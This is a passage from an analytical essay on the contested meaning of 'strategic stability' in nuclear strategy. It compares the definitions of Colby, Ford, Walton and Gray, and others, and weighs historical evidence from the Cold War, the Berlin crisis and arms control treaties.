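Colby responds to the paradox by preserving some reasons for using nuclear weapons. He calls a situation stable if no party has an incentive to use them "save for vindication of its vital interests in extreme circumstances". He means a response to major aggression against interests that are established, well understood and reasonable, when the victim has no other reasonable way to defend them. An ally's interests can qualify. He chose the word "vindicate" because it can mean to avenge, to set free, to assert or to defend, and he thinks nuclear deterrence involves all of these.

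Colby wants to keep first-strike stability but gives two reasons why it is not enough. The first is the stability-instability paradox. If neither of two states had any reason to use nuclear weapons first, nobody would need to worry that a conventional war, especially a small one, might turn nuclear, and an aggressor would have less to lose by starting one.

His second reason is that nobody could separate conventional and nuclear war so completely, and a government that believed it had done so would be dangerous. It might send its army across another country's most important red line, confident that nuclear weapons no longer mattered. The attacked country could still sensibly use a nuclear weapon, because it would probably care more about the outcome than the attacker did. It might also bet that the attacker would not retaliate with its full nuclear arsenal and bring on its own destruction.

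The first argument works against Warner's first level, which counts every incentive for first use as instability. It is weaker against Acton's definition, which excludes a losing state's motive for first use. If the only incentive for first use were to stop a conventional invasion, both Acton and Colby could call the relationship stable. The second argument, about how officials behave once they think a nuclear balance is stable, is plausible, but Colby offers no historical case of a government that made this mistake.

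Much of Colby's concern comes from extended deterrence, a promise to defend allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. A country that only has to deter attacks on itself can give up first use more easily than one that has promised to protect dozens of others. He writes that American governments have consistently concluded since the late 1960s that threatening an all-out strike, which would be irrational to carry out, was not enough to deter Moscow or reassure allies. They wanted the option of using a few weapons first, in a way that made at least minimal sense.

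Allies have become more worried since Colby wrote. In the United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), a bipartisan study group lists allies' doubts about American protection among the causes of declining stability. One fear is that the United States would abandon an ally rather than risk its own cities. The group explains that American defences against North Korean missiles were partly a response to this fear, because a president who could stop those missiles would be more likely to defend South Korea or Japan.

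### The forces that follow from Colby's definition

Colby applies his definition to countries that could devastate the United States even after an American first strike, which in 2013 meant Russia and China. Each side needs forces that can survive an attack and a command system that still works afterwards, but their forces don't have to be equal in number. Colby advises against a nationwide shield to stop Russian or Chinese missiles, since both countries could overwhelm it at lower cost and might adopt more dangerous postures to make sure their missiles got through. He doesn't object to a shield against North Korea or Iran.

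More unusually, Colby argues for small, controlled nuclear strikes to show an attacker that he has crossed a vital line and that worse may follow, while leaving him a way to stop. Colby imagines two enemies tied together beside a cliff, where one's threat to take them both over is more convincing once he has dragged them closer to the edge. A limited strike might use a few low-yield weapons against the bases from which the aggression began, and avoid cities, national command posts and long-range nuclear forces. The enemy also has to recognise the strike as limited, so the two governments need to be able to talk during the war. Colby also wants Russia and China to have limited options of their own, though he wants the American ones to be better, because a government that can only do nothing or launch everything might launch everything.

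In 2013 Colby thought that American forces were poorly equipped for this. Submarine missiles could get through air defences, but their warheads had yields of around 100 kilotons. Bombers could deliver smaller weapons but might not reach their targets. He proposed altering some of the submarines' W76 warheads so that only the first stage would explode, and putting four on each of two missiles per submarine. An enemy would see the same kind of missile coming whichever warhead it carried. Colby conceded that a separate, recognisable launcher would be ideal, but thought it would be too expensive and that Russian and Chinese sensors were probably not good enough to tell the difference.

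When he and Colby discussed Colby and Gerson's volume at the Carnegie Endowment in March 2013, Acton objected that the new warhead might deter slightly better but could do significant harm to strategic stability. Colby replied that Moscow and Beijing were unlikely to see it as a first-strike weapon. They disagreed partly about what foreign governments would think and partly about what strategic stability means. Acton saw a choice between better deterrence and more stability, whereas Colby considers a believable threat to defend vital interests part of stability. The Pentagon announced in February 2020 that the US Navy had fielded a low-yield version of the W76.

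### Who decides what is vital?

Colby's definition is useful before a crisis only if someone can already say which interests are vital. Sometimes this is easy, because alliances are public and governments publish their nuclear doctrines. Colby thought the American policy and the Russian doctrine of 2010 both met his standard. The American policy reserved first use for extreme circumstances, and the Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state.

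But a government can describe almost anything as vital. The United States Institute of Peace study group quotes Kim Jong Un, who said that North Korea's nuclear forces would take on a second mission, beyond deterring war, if anyone tried "to violate the fundamental interests of our state". This is close to Colby's formula, yet the study group cites it as a sign of growing danger. Colby could reply that the United States has not accepted a stable relationship with North Korea, or that Kim's idea of his interests is unreasonable. However, the two sides in a crisis are unlikely to agree on what is reasonable.

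They may also claim the same thing. Xi Jinping has promised to recover Taiwan, and American law provides for help with the island's defence. If Washington and Beijing both came to see Taiwan's future as vital, each might have an incentive to use nuclear weapons over it, and each would call the other the aggressor. Colby's wording does not clearly classify that situation as unstable. Even a leader who fires because he thinks an attack is coming could say he is defending his country's survival, the most vital interest of all. Colby excludes this case by also requiring first-strike stability.

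Colby defends the vagueness on the grounds that nobody can foresee the exact circumstances. He prefers "extreme circumstances" to "last resort" because an opponent might take the second phrase to mean that they could keep escalating and still stop in time. This is a good reason to keep a threat vague, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a relationship is stable. The vagueness is also hard to reconcile with his own warning about reckless attackers, who are more likely to cross a red line if they don't know where it is. The definition works best for interests that are obvious and belong to one side only, such as national survival or the territory of a long-standing treaty ally.

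### Ford: no gain from attacking another great power

Ford defines strategic stability as a situation in which no great power has a significant incentive to improve its position by using armed force directly against another. The definition covers incentives for any such war, not only for nuclear use. He loosely compares this situation to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

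Suppose two great powers, A and B, can each hold back or attack. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −80, −20 |
| **A attacks** | −20, −80 | −50, −50 |

If both hold back, each gets 0. Either side would get −20 by attacking alone, so neither has a reason to start a war. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, and the relationship is stable in Ford's sense. If A could win a quick war and gain 10 by attacking alone, peace would no longer be an equilibrium. The definition applies equally whether A's losses would come from nuclear retaliation or from an ordinary defeat.

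Ford does not count the superpowers' proxy wars, wars among small states, economic rivalry, or attempts to bring down another government without attacking it as instability. He accepts that small wars can grow. In Korea, American and Chinese troops fought each other directly, though the fighting did not spread into a wider war between their countries. He would call a system stable to the degree that it resists this kind of escalation.

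Ford doesn't assume that stability is good, because a stable balance protects whatever arrangement exists. If Britain and France had gone to war over Austria or Czechoslovakia in 1938, they would have upset strategic stability in Europe, but they might have prevented something worse. A year later, Germany and the Soviet Union secured peace with each other through a pact that let them divide Poland. Stability can also protect a rising power until it is ready to fight. Ford still thinks ruling out general war is usually a very good idea, especially where several great powers have nuclear weapons.

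Ford also separates nuclear stability from strategic stability. Nuclear weapons can deter a conventional attack as well as a nuclear one, and the United States first used them to win a conventional war. If two arsenals cancelled each other out so completely that nobody could imagine using either, the nuclear balance would be perfectly stable, but the side with the stronger army might invade. Ford concludes that nuclear weapons can prevent great-power war only if there is a real chance they will be used. He makes the same objection to complete nuclear disarmament, which could remove an important reason for not fighting. In his terms, the stability–instability paradox is a case in which nuclear stability undermines strategic stability.

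### Accidents and false alarms

Ford admits that his model does not account well for accidents. It assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits and are not badly wrong about each other's capabilities, and he says that an accidental war might still occur between powers in a stable relationship. This weakness is hard to avoid when a missile goes off through a technical fault, since nobody had an incentive to fire it. But a leader who responds to a false alarm may be perfectly rational, like the players in Schelling's model, and the early theorists worried most about such a leader.

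Ford's definition misses this danger. In the table above, war is also an equilibrium. If A expects B to attack, A gets −50 by attacking and −80 by holding back. With these numbers, A should attack once it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to do so, even though A would much prefer peace. Ford's definition compares attacking only with a continued stalemate, a comparison Kent had rejected. Two countries with their bombers lined up on open runways could count as stable under it, as long as a surprise attack would still leave the attacker worse off than peace.

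The assumption of rationality is therefore not the main difficulty. Ford could include the false alarm by asking whether peace would survive a moderate rise in suspicion, which would bring first-strike stability back into his definition. He already reasons this way about particular weapons, accepting the usual view that land-based missiles with many warheads are destabilising because they tempt an enemy to strike first in a crisis.

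### How arms control can destabilise

Ford thinks arms control can make the world more or less stable, even if every party obeys the treaty, though many officials and experts assume it is stabilizing. One danger is that it fixes forces in a pattern that later becomes unsafe. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and Russia keep only submarine missiles, which strategists usually consider the safest kind. If one side then discovers how to find submarines, the other has nothing else to rely on. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued that cheating matters more when arsenals are very small. A hidden stock of 50 missiles doubles the cheater's force if a treaty allows each side 50, but adds only 5 percent if it allows 1,000.

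Ford's main historical example is the 1972 treaty that banned nationwide missile defences in the United States and the Soviet Union. By 2001 American officials were more worried about North Korean and Iranian missiles than about an arms race with Russia, and announced that the United States would withdraw. But Ford concedes that keeping the treaty would not necessarily have made war between the existing great powers more likely. The case is therefore a weak example of strategic instability as he defines it.

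Ford has a better example of treaties that push competition into a worse form. In 1972 Washington and Moscow also limited the number of their long-range missiles, which gave them more reason to put several warheads on each one. An attacker who uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten eliminates eight more warheads than it uses. The first American missiles of this kind had appeared in 1970, and both sides would have built some anyway, so the treaty was only partly responsible. Ford also suspects some governments of proposing treaties for advantage. Russia and China have proposed a ban on weapons in space that would not cover the ground-based weapons they can use to threaten American satellites.

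Unlike writers who make arms race stability half of the concept, Ford does not define arms races as unstable in themselves. Evenly matched rivals may build weapons for years without either gaining a reason to attack. The race becomes unstable when one side is about to win, because it may use its lead, or the other may attack before it is too late. A treaty is therefore stabilising if it prevents either side from winning, or if it bans land-based missiles with several warheads, provided the usual theory about them is right. Exchanges of information can also help by stopping a government from arming against a threat that doesn't exist.

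He is more doubtful about promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A country with overwhelming conventional forces can make this promise believably, but it has little need for first use. A country that might lose a war without nuclear weapons would be under great pressure to break the promise. If a stronger neighbour did believe the promise, it might feel free to attack.

### Ford's later versions

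In *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership*, Ford (2020) repeated his definition almost unchanged and applied it to China. He argued that a large lead in military technology could give a country a reason to use force even if the nuclear balance stayed the same. A growing Chinese arsenal might also deter a strong response to smaller acts of aggression.

Four years later, Ford (2024) extended this argument to Russia in *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. He argues that stable adversaries have no incentive for any kind of attack on each other or each other's allies. He accuses Vladimir Putin of using nuclear threats as an "offensive nuclear umbrella" to discourage the West from stopping a conventional war against Russia's neighbours. He adds that stability should not depend on good faith, since the right incentives ought to restrain even a ruthless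 government.

Including allies in the definition fills a gap, because an attack on Poland or Japan could bring in the United States. Ford's wording doesn't cover Ukraine, which is neither a great power nor a member of NATO, so the invasion does not in itself count as strategic instability. He is more concerned with what might follow, and thinks a nuclear exchange is more likely to grow out of a regional war than to begin with a surprise first strike. If he is right, calculations of first-strike stability leave out much of the danger. Acton could answer that regional wars are dangerous partly because they make governments afraid for their nuclear forces, a fear his own definition already covers.

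Ford also belonged to the United States Institute of Peace study group, whose 2025 definition combines elements of his and Colby's. Under this definition, relations between states that threaten each other's existence are stable if their political relations and military balance give them "neither a compelling need nor a viable opportunity" to advance their interests by force, especially nuclear force, at the expense of the other's vital interests. Colby had used vital interests to define when a state may use nuclear weapons, while the group uses them to define what its rival must have no reason to attack. Ford (2025), in *USIP's Clarion Call on Strategic Stability*, calls the new wording "a valuable conceptual advance". It shares with Colby's definition the problem of deciding which interests are vital, and it adds political relations, which neither Ford nor Colby had included in their 2013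 definitions.

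## The broad definition: stability as the state of political relations

Ford's definition covers war with any kind of weapon, but it still depends on what one great power would gain by attacking another. The strategy scholars Dale Walton and Colin Gray, in another chapter of Colby and Gerson's volume, think that stability reflects the overall condition of the international system. They contrast "weapons-oriented" and "holistic" conceptions of stability. A weapons-oriented analyst, such as Wohlstetter or Kent, studies how changes in the military balance affect the chance of war, and so looks at the number of warheads, how well each side protects them, and what missile defences they would face. A holistic analyst treats the military balance as one influence among many, alongside economic growth, religion, ideology, technology, geography and national memories of past wars, any of which may matter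 most in a given case.

Walton and Gray think weapons matter. A badly designed nuclear strategy could put hundreds of millions of lives at risk, and they think American officials were right to design theirs so carefully. But in their view, the superpowers built their arsenals because they distrusted each other for ideological, historical and geopolitical reasons, so nuclear weapons did not cause the Cold War any more than tanks caused the Second World War.

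Gray had already complained in 1980 that no neutral discussion of stability was possible, because people who debated it were really arguing about which forces and doctrines would deter best. He argued for one side himself in "Victory Is Possible", an essay he and Keith Payne published that year, which urged the United States to prepare to win a nuclear war.

### 1988 and 1989

The chapter's main evidence is a comparison of 1988 and 1989. In 1988 very few people expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall. By the autumn of 1989 they were falling, and nobody could safely predict how Moscow would react. The nuclear balance had hardly changed, so an analyst who looked only at warheads and silos would have found the same degree of stability in both years.

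Walton and Gray doubt that the details of the arsenals decided whether there was a third world war. They give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev's personality and values, the caution of George H. W. Bush's administration, and luck. For twenty years, officials had argued over questions like how much weight a Soviet SS-19 missile could carry, but hardly anyone had worked out how to keep the Soviet Union from lashing out if its empire began to collapse. This is the most practical part of their case, because a government that thinks of stability as a property of arsenals will have its experts study arsenals rather than political dangers like this one.

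The example is weaker evidence against the narrow definition than it seems. Acton's test is whether either superpower feared that the other might use nuclear weapons first, and the chapter contains no evidence that this fear grew in 1989. Secure arsenals may even help to explain why the upheaval stayed peaceful, since losing Poland was less dangerous for a Soviet leader whom nobody could disarm. Legvold and Chyba (2020), in *Meeting the Challenges of a New Nuclear Age*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that they edited, think it likely that nuclear weapons have made the major powers more cautious about fighting each other.

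It is also unclear how close a great-power war was. The Soviet army had crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and neither invasion led to war with the United States. If the army had done the same in East Germany, many people might have died without a wider war.

The leader in the earlier example should strike first only if he thinks an enemy attack is more than 70 percent likely. Political relations change his estimate of that likelihood, while the forces on both sides set the threshold. Suppose he puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent in a quiet year and at 20 percent in a year when alliances are falling apart. At 20 percent he still has no reason to strike, but he would have one if both sides' missiles were so exposed that his threshold was only 15 percent. Walton and Gray are right that an analyst who knows only the threshold can't tell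 how close war is. But the early theorists had good reason to care about the threshold, because it determines how much political trouble two countries can survive.

### Treaties that came after the peace

Walton and Gray find a second argument in the history of arms control. During the Cold War, supporters of arms control hoped that treaties would strengthen a fragile peace, but the deepest cuts came once the peace seemed robust. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on reducing their long-range nuclear forces in 1982 and signed the resulting treaty, START I, in July 1991, twenty months after the Berlin Wall opened. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads. New START, signed in 2010, allowed 1,550, though the two treaties counted warheads differently. Leaders could agree to such cuts because they no longer thought a nuclear war between their countries was likely.

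The form of the treaties changed much less than the relationship between Washington and Moscow did. When the first talks opened in 1969, the United States was ahead in warheads and the Soviet Union would not accept staying behind. Arms controllers then made rough equality part of their definition of stability, on the theory that neither side would be tempted to press an advantage in a crisis. Negotiators kept writing equal limits after the Soviet Union collapsed. George W. Bush's administration took office intending to break the link between equality and stability, but it soon signed a treaty not radically different from the earlier ones.

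Legvold sees the same pattern in the 1970s. The ideas of Brodie, Schelling and Wohlstetter were most influential between 1969 and 1973, when leaders on both sides were ready to moderate their rivalry. When relations worsen, governments worry less about stability and more about whether their own forces are adequate. He thinks it is close to fantasy to expect India and Pakistan to agree on a concept of crisis stability while they are still quarrelling over Kashmir.

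Walton and Gray conclude that arms control cannot reliably increase stability. They accept that a treaty may calm a particular government's fears, but think bad events easily overwhelm this effect. In the 1920s, which they call the golden age of arms control, the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. The Great Depression then created the conditions for aggressive nationalism and war.

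The order of events suggests that good relations make deep cuts easier, but it doesn't show that treaties do nothing for relations. Leaders who want a calmer rivalry are also the ones most likely to sign treaties, so the two effects are hard to separate. One important treaty also came before the revolutions of 1989. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, which could reach their targets with much less warning than intercontinental ones. Legvold and Chyba credit this agreement with freeing Moscow and European capitals from the fear of attack at such short notice, and think that the treaties of 1969 to 2010 gradually moderated the nuclear competition. The naval treaties could not withstand the political collapse of the 1930s, but they may still have been useful before it.

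The historian James Cameron, who contributed to the *Daedalus* issue, supports the political view in a different way. He argues that the superpowers used arms control to preserve their dominance at the expense of their allies' military options. For instance, both valued the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as a barrier to a German bomb. If he is right, the treaties were partly political from the start, and judging them only by their effect on a first strike would miss much of their purpose.

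### Silver, printing presses and a century of war

Walton and Gray use sixteenth-century Europe to show how many things can unsettle an international system. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires and began to draw a huge income from the Americas. In 1517 Martin Luther challenged the sale of indulgences, and printers helped turn a dispute among clergymen into a mass movement. Henry VIII broke with Rome because he wanted a male heir and a new wife. An analyst who counted soldiers and ships would have had little reason to study any of this. But Spanish silver paid for armies, the Reformation gave people a reason to fight, and Europe went through more than a century of religious and political war.

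The Peace of Westphalia ended the fighting in Germany in 1648. It became possible only after religious passions had cooled and Spain had lost some of its advantage over the other powers. The settlement then encouraged further stability, although France and Spain kept fighting each other until 1659. Walton and Gray describe a similar sequence in arms control after 1989, when conditions improved first and the agreements followed.

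They see a similar mix of pressures in the twenty-first century, with faster economic and social change, religious revivals in several regions, and a growing number of great powers. They doubt, for example, that mutual assured destruction can prevent a naval clash between China and the United States over Taiwan. Their advice therefore covers foreign policy as a whole. They want the United States to remain the strongest single power, discourage hostile alliances such as one between Russia and China, build institutions that reduce enmity, and prepare to win a great-power war if it cannot prevent one. The last two aims may conflict, because preparing to win a war could frighten the governments that the institutions are meant to reassure.

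### What Walton and Gray concede

Walton and Gray describe a continuum from extremely stable to extremely unstable, but concede that nobody can reliably measure where the international system lies on it at a given time. The best anyone can offer is an educated guess. They admit that the wars of religion are easier to explain now than they would have been to predict in 1517, and say the same of the First World War, which most thoughtful observers did not expect even after the assassination that set it off. They treat perfect stability as a "Platonic ideal", useful as a yardstick but impossible to reach. They considered discarding the term, but kept it because some periods are more prone to great-power war than others.

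They also warn that confidence in stability can be dangerous. A leader who believes a rival badly wants peace may make threats to please voters at home, expecting the crisis to end quietly. Usually it does, but sometimes the rival is less patient than the leader thought. Colby had a similar worry about governments that believed conventional war could never turn nuclear.

The chapter is less clear about what is unstable. Walton and Gray usually use instability to mean a high risk of war between great powers. But they also say that the revolutions of 1989 and the Soviet collapse demolished a system that had seemed stable, and that instability sometimes allows good change. Here they mean that the political order may fall. An order can fall without a great-power war, as this one did, or last for decades while its members remain close to war. Someone who calls a period unstable should therefore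 say which danger they mean.

### More causes or more outcomes

Since the Cold War, many other writers have called for a broader view of strategic stability. Some want to consider more causes of nuclear war, while others want the term to cover outcomes besides nuclear war.

Counting more outcomes as instability changes the definition of strategic stability, but considering more causes of the same outcomes does not. If a cyberattack makes a government so afraid for its missiles that it considers firing them, the relationship is unstable even in the narrow sense, and an analyst who ignores cyberattacks is applying the narrow definition badly. But if a nuclear power invades a weaker neighbour and no government has any reason to use or build nuclear weapons, the invasion is strategic instability only under a definition that counts other outcomes.

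In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026), who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds many causes of instability but no outcomes. He uses Warner's first level, which covers only nuclear use and build-ups. He begins with Operation Spider Web in June 2025, when Ukraine sent 117 drones against airfields across Russia. The drones reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each, and they disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers, among other aircraft. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was apparently aiming at the aircraft that had been firing cruise missiles at it. But the Russian government had to judge whether Ukraine meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, though officials did not.

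Wan also worries about false information. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, mainstream broadcasters on both sides carried fabricated reports of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. A government that believed such a report in a future crisis might think its nuclear forces were in danger. Small cyberattacks could have a similar effect if they added up until the victim stopped treating them as minor. Wan urges nuclear-armed states to "revisit" strategic stability, mainly by explaining what they think threatens it and working out how a crisis might spread from one kind of weapon to another.

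Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise keep nuclear use as the outcome. They share Acton's concern about non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, and add that more countries are acquiring the conventional and cyber weapons needed for such attacks. Shorter warning times may also push leaders from careful calculation towards snap judgements. In a note they cite Matthew Kroenig, who doubts that new technology will matter more than politics. This doubt fits the holistic view, but it concerns the causes of nuclear war and gives no reason to redefine strategic stability.

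In his essay for Legvold and Chyba's collection, Christopher Chyba explicitly sets aside definitions that cover whether states are tempted to go to war at all, then considers how technologies from gene editing to satellite surveillance might lead to nuclear use. A government might answer a very destructive biological attack with nuclear weapons, even though the attack is not a first strike. An attacker who expected to stay anonymous would be harder to deter, and the victim might retaliate against the country it suspected. A state that found a spy inside its nuclear command network might not know whether the intruder wanted information or was preparing an attack.

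The number of nuclear powers can also be a cause. Steven Miller, another contributor, cites American defences against North Korean missiles. China sees them as groundwork for a larger system aimed at its own forces, and its response may affect what India builds. Pakistan may then react to India, although neither India nor Pakistan had any part in the original dispute. Legvold's working group, whose members included Acton and Colby, mostly doubted that one definition could serve so many rivalries. Nearly all of them preferred to ask how inadvertent nuclear war would be likely to start between each pair of countries. War between India and Pakistan might turn nuclear if Pakistan used nuclear weapons against an invading army, and war between the United States and China might do so if a conventional attack unintentionally hit nuclear forces or warning systems. Legvold writes of broadening "the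 concept or at least the factors favoring it", which leaves open whether the definition should change or only the list of causes.

Ford includes non-nuclear war among the outcomes. *Strategic Stability and the Future of Arms Control*, published in per Concordiam, broadens crisis stability in the same way, defining it as having no incentive to use any form of military force, whereas most of the writers above apply the term only to nuclear use. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, gives both a narrow definition, no incentive for a disarming nuclear first strike, and a broad one, no military conflict between nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, so their relations were not stable under the broad definition, whether or not either had a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons.

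Payne (2021), in *Redefining “Stability” for the New Post-Cold War Era*, adds both causes and outcomes to the definition of stability. He objects to the Cold War theory that missile defences and weapons able to destroy enemy missiles are destabilising. He thinks this theory leaves out a cause, which is that some opponents' leaders see the world differently from Soviet ones and may be harder to deter. He also wants stability to take account of the outcomes of reassuring allies, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and stopping governments that use nuclear threats to help them change borders by force. A weapon that is destabilising under the old theory might then be necessary for stability. But Kent and Thaler's objection to nationwide missile defences could still apply to a nationwide defence that also protected allies.

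*Mutual Assured Stability*, a 2012 report by the International Security Advisory Board, which advised the US State Department, describes the broadest outcome. It considers how to move from mutual assured destruction to a world of interdependent states with reasons to cooperate on political, military and economic matters. The board conceded that such a relationship with Russia would be "very difficult, if achievable at all", according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, and Russia seized Crimea less than two years later.

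Celeste Wallander, an American specialist on Russia, defined mutually assured stability as a condition in which neither side has the intention or the capability to exercise unilateral advantage over the other. Even the United States and Canada would fail this standard, because the United States has the capability to take advantage of Canada whether or not it intends to. Walton and Gray, who favour a broad definition themselves, called mutual assured stability little more than a vague concept.

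Their definition adds both causes and outcomes, but their evidence mostly supports adding causes. The events of 1989 show that political change can alter the risk of war while the weapons stay the same, which matters even to someone concerned only with nuclear war. To justify adding outcomes, they would need to argue separately that conventional great-power war, or the collapse of a political order, belongs under the same term as a nuclear first strike. Their best argument is that great-power war is the disaster strategists most want to prevent, however it starts. This is a good reason to study all its causes, but strategists could do so and still reserve "strategic stability" for the nuclear part of the problem.

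## The case for abandoning the concept, and the historical evidence

Some critics think the concept of strategic stability does not deserve even that smaller role. They argue that fear of a first strike has never been an important cause of war, so a concept defined by that fear leads analysts to focus on the wrong danger. Others have studied the concept's history and found that its inventors did not follow it consistently, or had interests of their own in promoting it. Most of these critics would drop the Cold War theory behind the term, but few want to give up the term itself. Payne and Dodge (2021), in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, complained that even Americans had no agreed contemporary meaning for it, but they wanted the government to settle on one.

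### Do governments attack because they fear attack?

Wohlstetter, whose study of bomber bases did much to start the subject, later became a sceptic. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse complained that theorists attributed attacks mainly to a mistaken fear of being attacked. Acton treats this complaint as a rejection of the whole concept. Wohlstetter's view had changed less than it seems, since most of his 1958 paper concerned an aggressor who might see a chance to win without suffering much damage.

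Frank Harvey, a Canadian political scientist, argued in 2003 that the concept had lost any usefulness when the Cold War ended. In a passage that Acton quotes, Harvey wrote that trade was a better guide than military competition to how the United States and Russia would behave, and that a large war between them was increasingly unlikely. He saw "no compelling reason to expect this to change". Russia has since seized Crimea and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite great damage to its trade, and has made nuclear threats while doing so. Harvey may still be right that politics and economics drive conflict, but his forecast that the nuclear balance would stop mattering has proved wrong.

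Yost (2011), a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, made the fullest case in *Strategic Stability in the Cold War*. He asked how much the American models of first-strike, crisis and arms race stability had helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers. He thought their supporters had overestimated them, and he gave two other reasons for the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union were so much stronger than every other country that no general war could begin without them, and both governments deeply feared nuclear war. A Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, remembered a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was really only an exercise.

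Yost also points to the Cuban missile crisis. By one estimate, the United States then had at least nine times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union. If peace depended on the two sides having similar forces, it should have failed in October 1962. Instead, Kennedy chose a naval "quarantine" over an attack. According to his brother Robert, he reminded congressional leaders that the Soviets could answer an attack with missiles that would kill many millions of Americans.

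This is good evidence that the peace did not depend on equal forces. But Kennedy's reason for holding back was close to Schelling's theory, because he could not count on destroying every Soviet missile before launch. A few missiles that might survive deterred him as theorists expected a second-strike capability to do. Later in the 1960s the Pentagon set a much higher standard, the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry in retaliation. The crisis suggests that far less can deter a cautious president.

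Acton denies that fear of nuclear war rivals his own explanation. Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same. A government with such plans could risk waiting in a crisis only if it thought the Americans saw nothing to gain by striking first. On this account, fear restrained both sides because neither expected to escape damage by striking early. Yost accepts a little of this, writing that secure second-strike forces may have contributed to stability from the late 1960s, though probably less than politics did.

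### Schelling's advice on Berlin

In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), the historian Francis Gavin recalled that people treated stability as "an unalloyed good like motherhood and apple pie" but could not say what it meant. His *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) traces part of the confusion to Schelling, the theory's most famous author, who recommended two contradictory policies at almost the same time. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), written with Morton Halperin, Schelling wanted the superpowers to free each other from the fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* and a later book, he explained how a government could get its way by deliberately raising the danger of a war that neither side wanted.

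Schelling gave the second kind of advice during the Berlin crisis of 1961. West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, where NATO could not defend it with conventional forces, and Khrushchev was threatening its Western status. That July, Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling considered how to use nuclear weapons if the fighting went badly. Schelling advised planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which destroying a target mattered less than the message it sent to Moscow. Gavin takes this to mean being ready to explode a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory simply to show resolve. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later called the idea a mug's game. He argued that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided that a first strike was sensible.

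Nitze's objection is an argument about first-strike stability. If neither side can disarm the other, a Soviet leader who sees one weapon explode gains little by firing all of his own. If his missiles are vulnerable, he may take the explosion for the start of a full attack and launch while he can. Soviet long-range forces were few and vulnerable in 1961, so Schelling was proposing to manipulate risk when his other work implied that doing so was most dangerous. Manipulating risk and seeking first-strike stability would have been more compatible ten years later.

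The two aims would still have conflicted, because a threat of this kind works only by making war more likely. Gavin quotes a 1993 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who noticed that Schelling stresses reassurance when he writes about arms control and the danger of looking weak when he writes about deterrence. A government that wants both safety and influence has to decide how much of the first to give up for the second. That is a reason not to treat stability as the only aim of nuclear policy, but no reason to think the concept is confused. Gavin asks only that people use the term more precisely and learn its history.

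### What the United States wanted for its allies

Gavin has a stronger argument about American aims. Deterring an attack on the United States was fairly easy. But Washington also wanted to protect West Germany and to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, which he thinks could have led to war with the Soviet Union. West German leaders needed to believe that the Americans would answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, and would use them on Warsaw Pact territory rather than German soil. Keeping that promise required forces that could strike early and destroy Soviet weapons, which Schelling's theory counts as destabilising. Gavin concludes that strategic stability between the superpowers was incompatible with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

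Gavin also draws support from the order of events. The contest over Berlin ended around 1963 in a political bargain, in which the United States agreed to keep West Germany non-nuclear and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on the city. The United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority then. Relations broke down again later in the 1970s, after both sides had secure forces and had signed treaties limiting their missiles and missile defences. This sequence is hard to reconcile with the view that stable arsenals bring friendlier relations. It does not contradict Schelling's model or Acton's definition, since neither implies that relations will improve. Gavin does not blame the breakdown on stability.

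"Not compatible" goes too far, however. Soviet missiles could destroy American cities for the last two decades of the Cold War, and in that time West Germany neither left NATO nor built nuclear weapons. Yost, who worries about allies as much as Gavin does, thinks that friends and enemies generally believed the American promise to defend its allies, partly because so many American troops were stationed in Europe. Nobody can know whether they would have kept believing it if the United States had settled for a purely retaliatory force, because it never did. After 1972 it spent enormous sums on accurate new missiles such as the MX and Trident D-5.

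The Soviet SS-20 missile causes a different problem for the theory. It was mobile and therefore hard to destroy, and American arms control negotiators had described both qualities as stabilising. Gavin, citing the historian Susan Colbourn, notes that Soviet officials could defend the missile by those same criteria. Yet it was aimed at Western Europe, and its deployment set off the last great crisis of the Cold War. The negotiators' criteria did not cover what a weapon could destroy, which Schelling had also asked about.

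### Who gained from the doctrine

In *Strange Stability*, Wilson (2025) asks where the doctrine came from and whom it served. He shows that the vocabulary of nuclear strategy came from other fields. "Deterrence", for example, was a criminology term for the effect of punishment on would-be criminals, and lawyers brought it into the nuclear debate. Senator Brien McMahon, who used it in Congress in September 1951, had lectured on the theory of criminal deterrence as a Justice Department official in the 1930s. Wilson thinks that "stability" was also a borrowed metaphor and disputes the usual view that it followed naturally from the facts about weapons.

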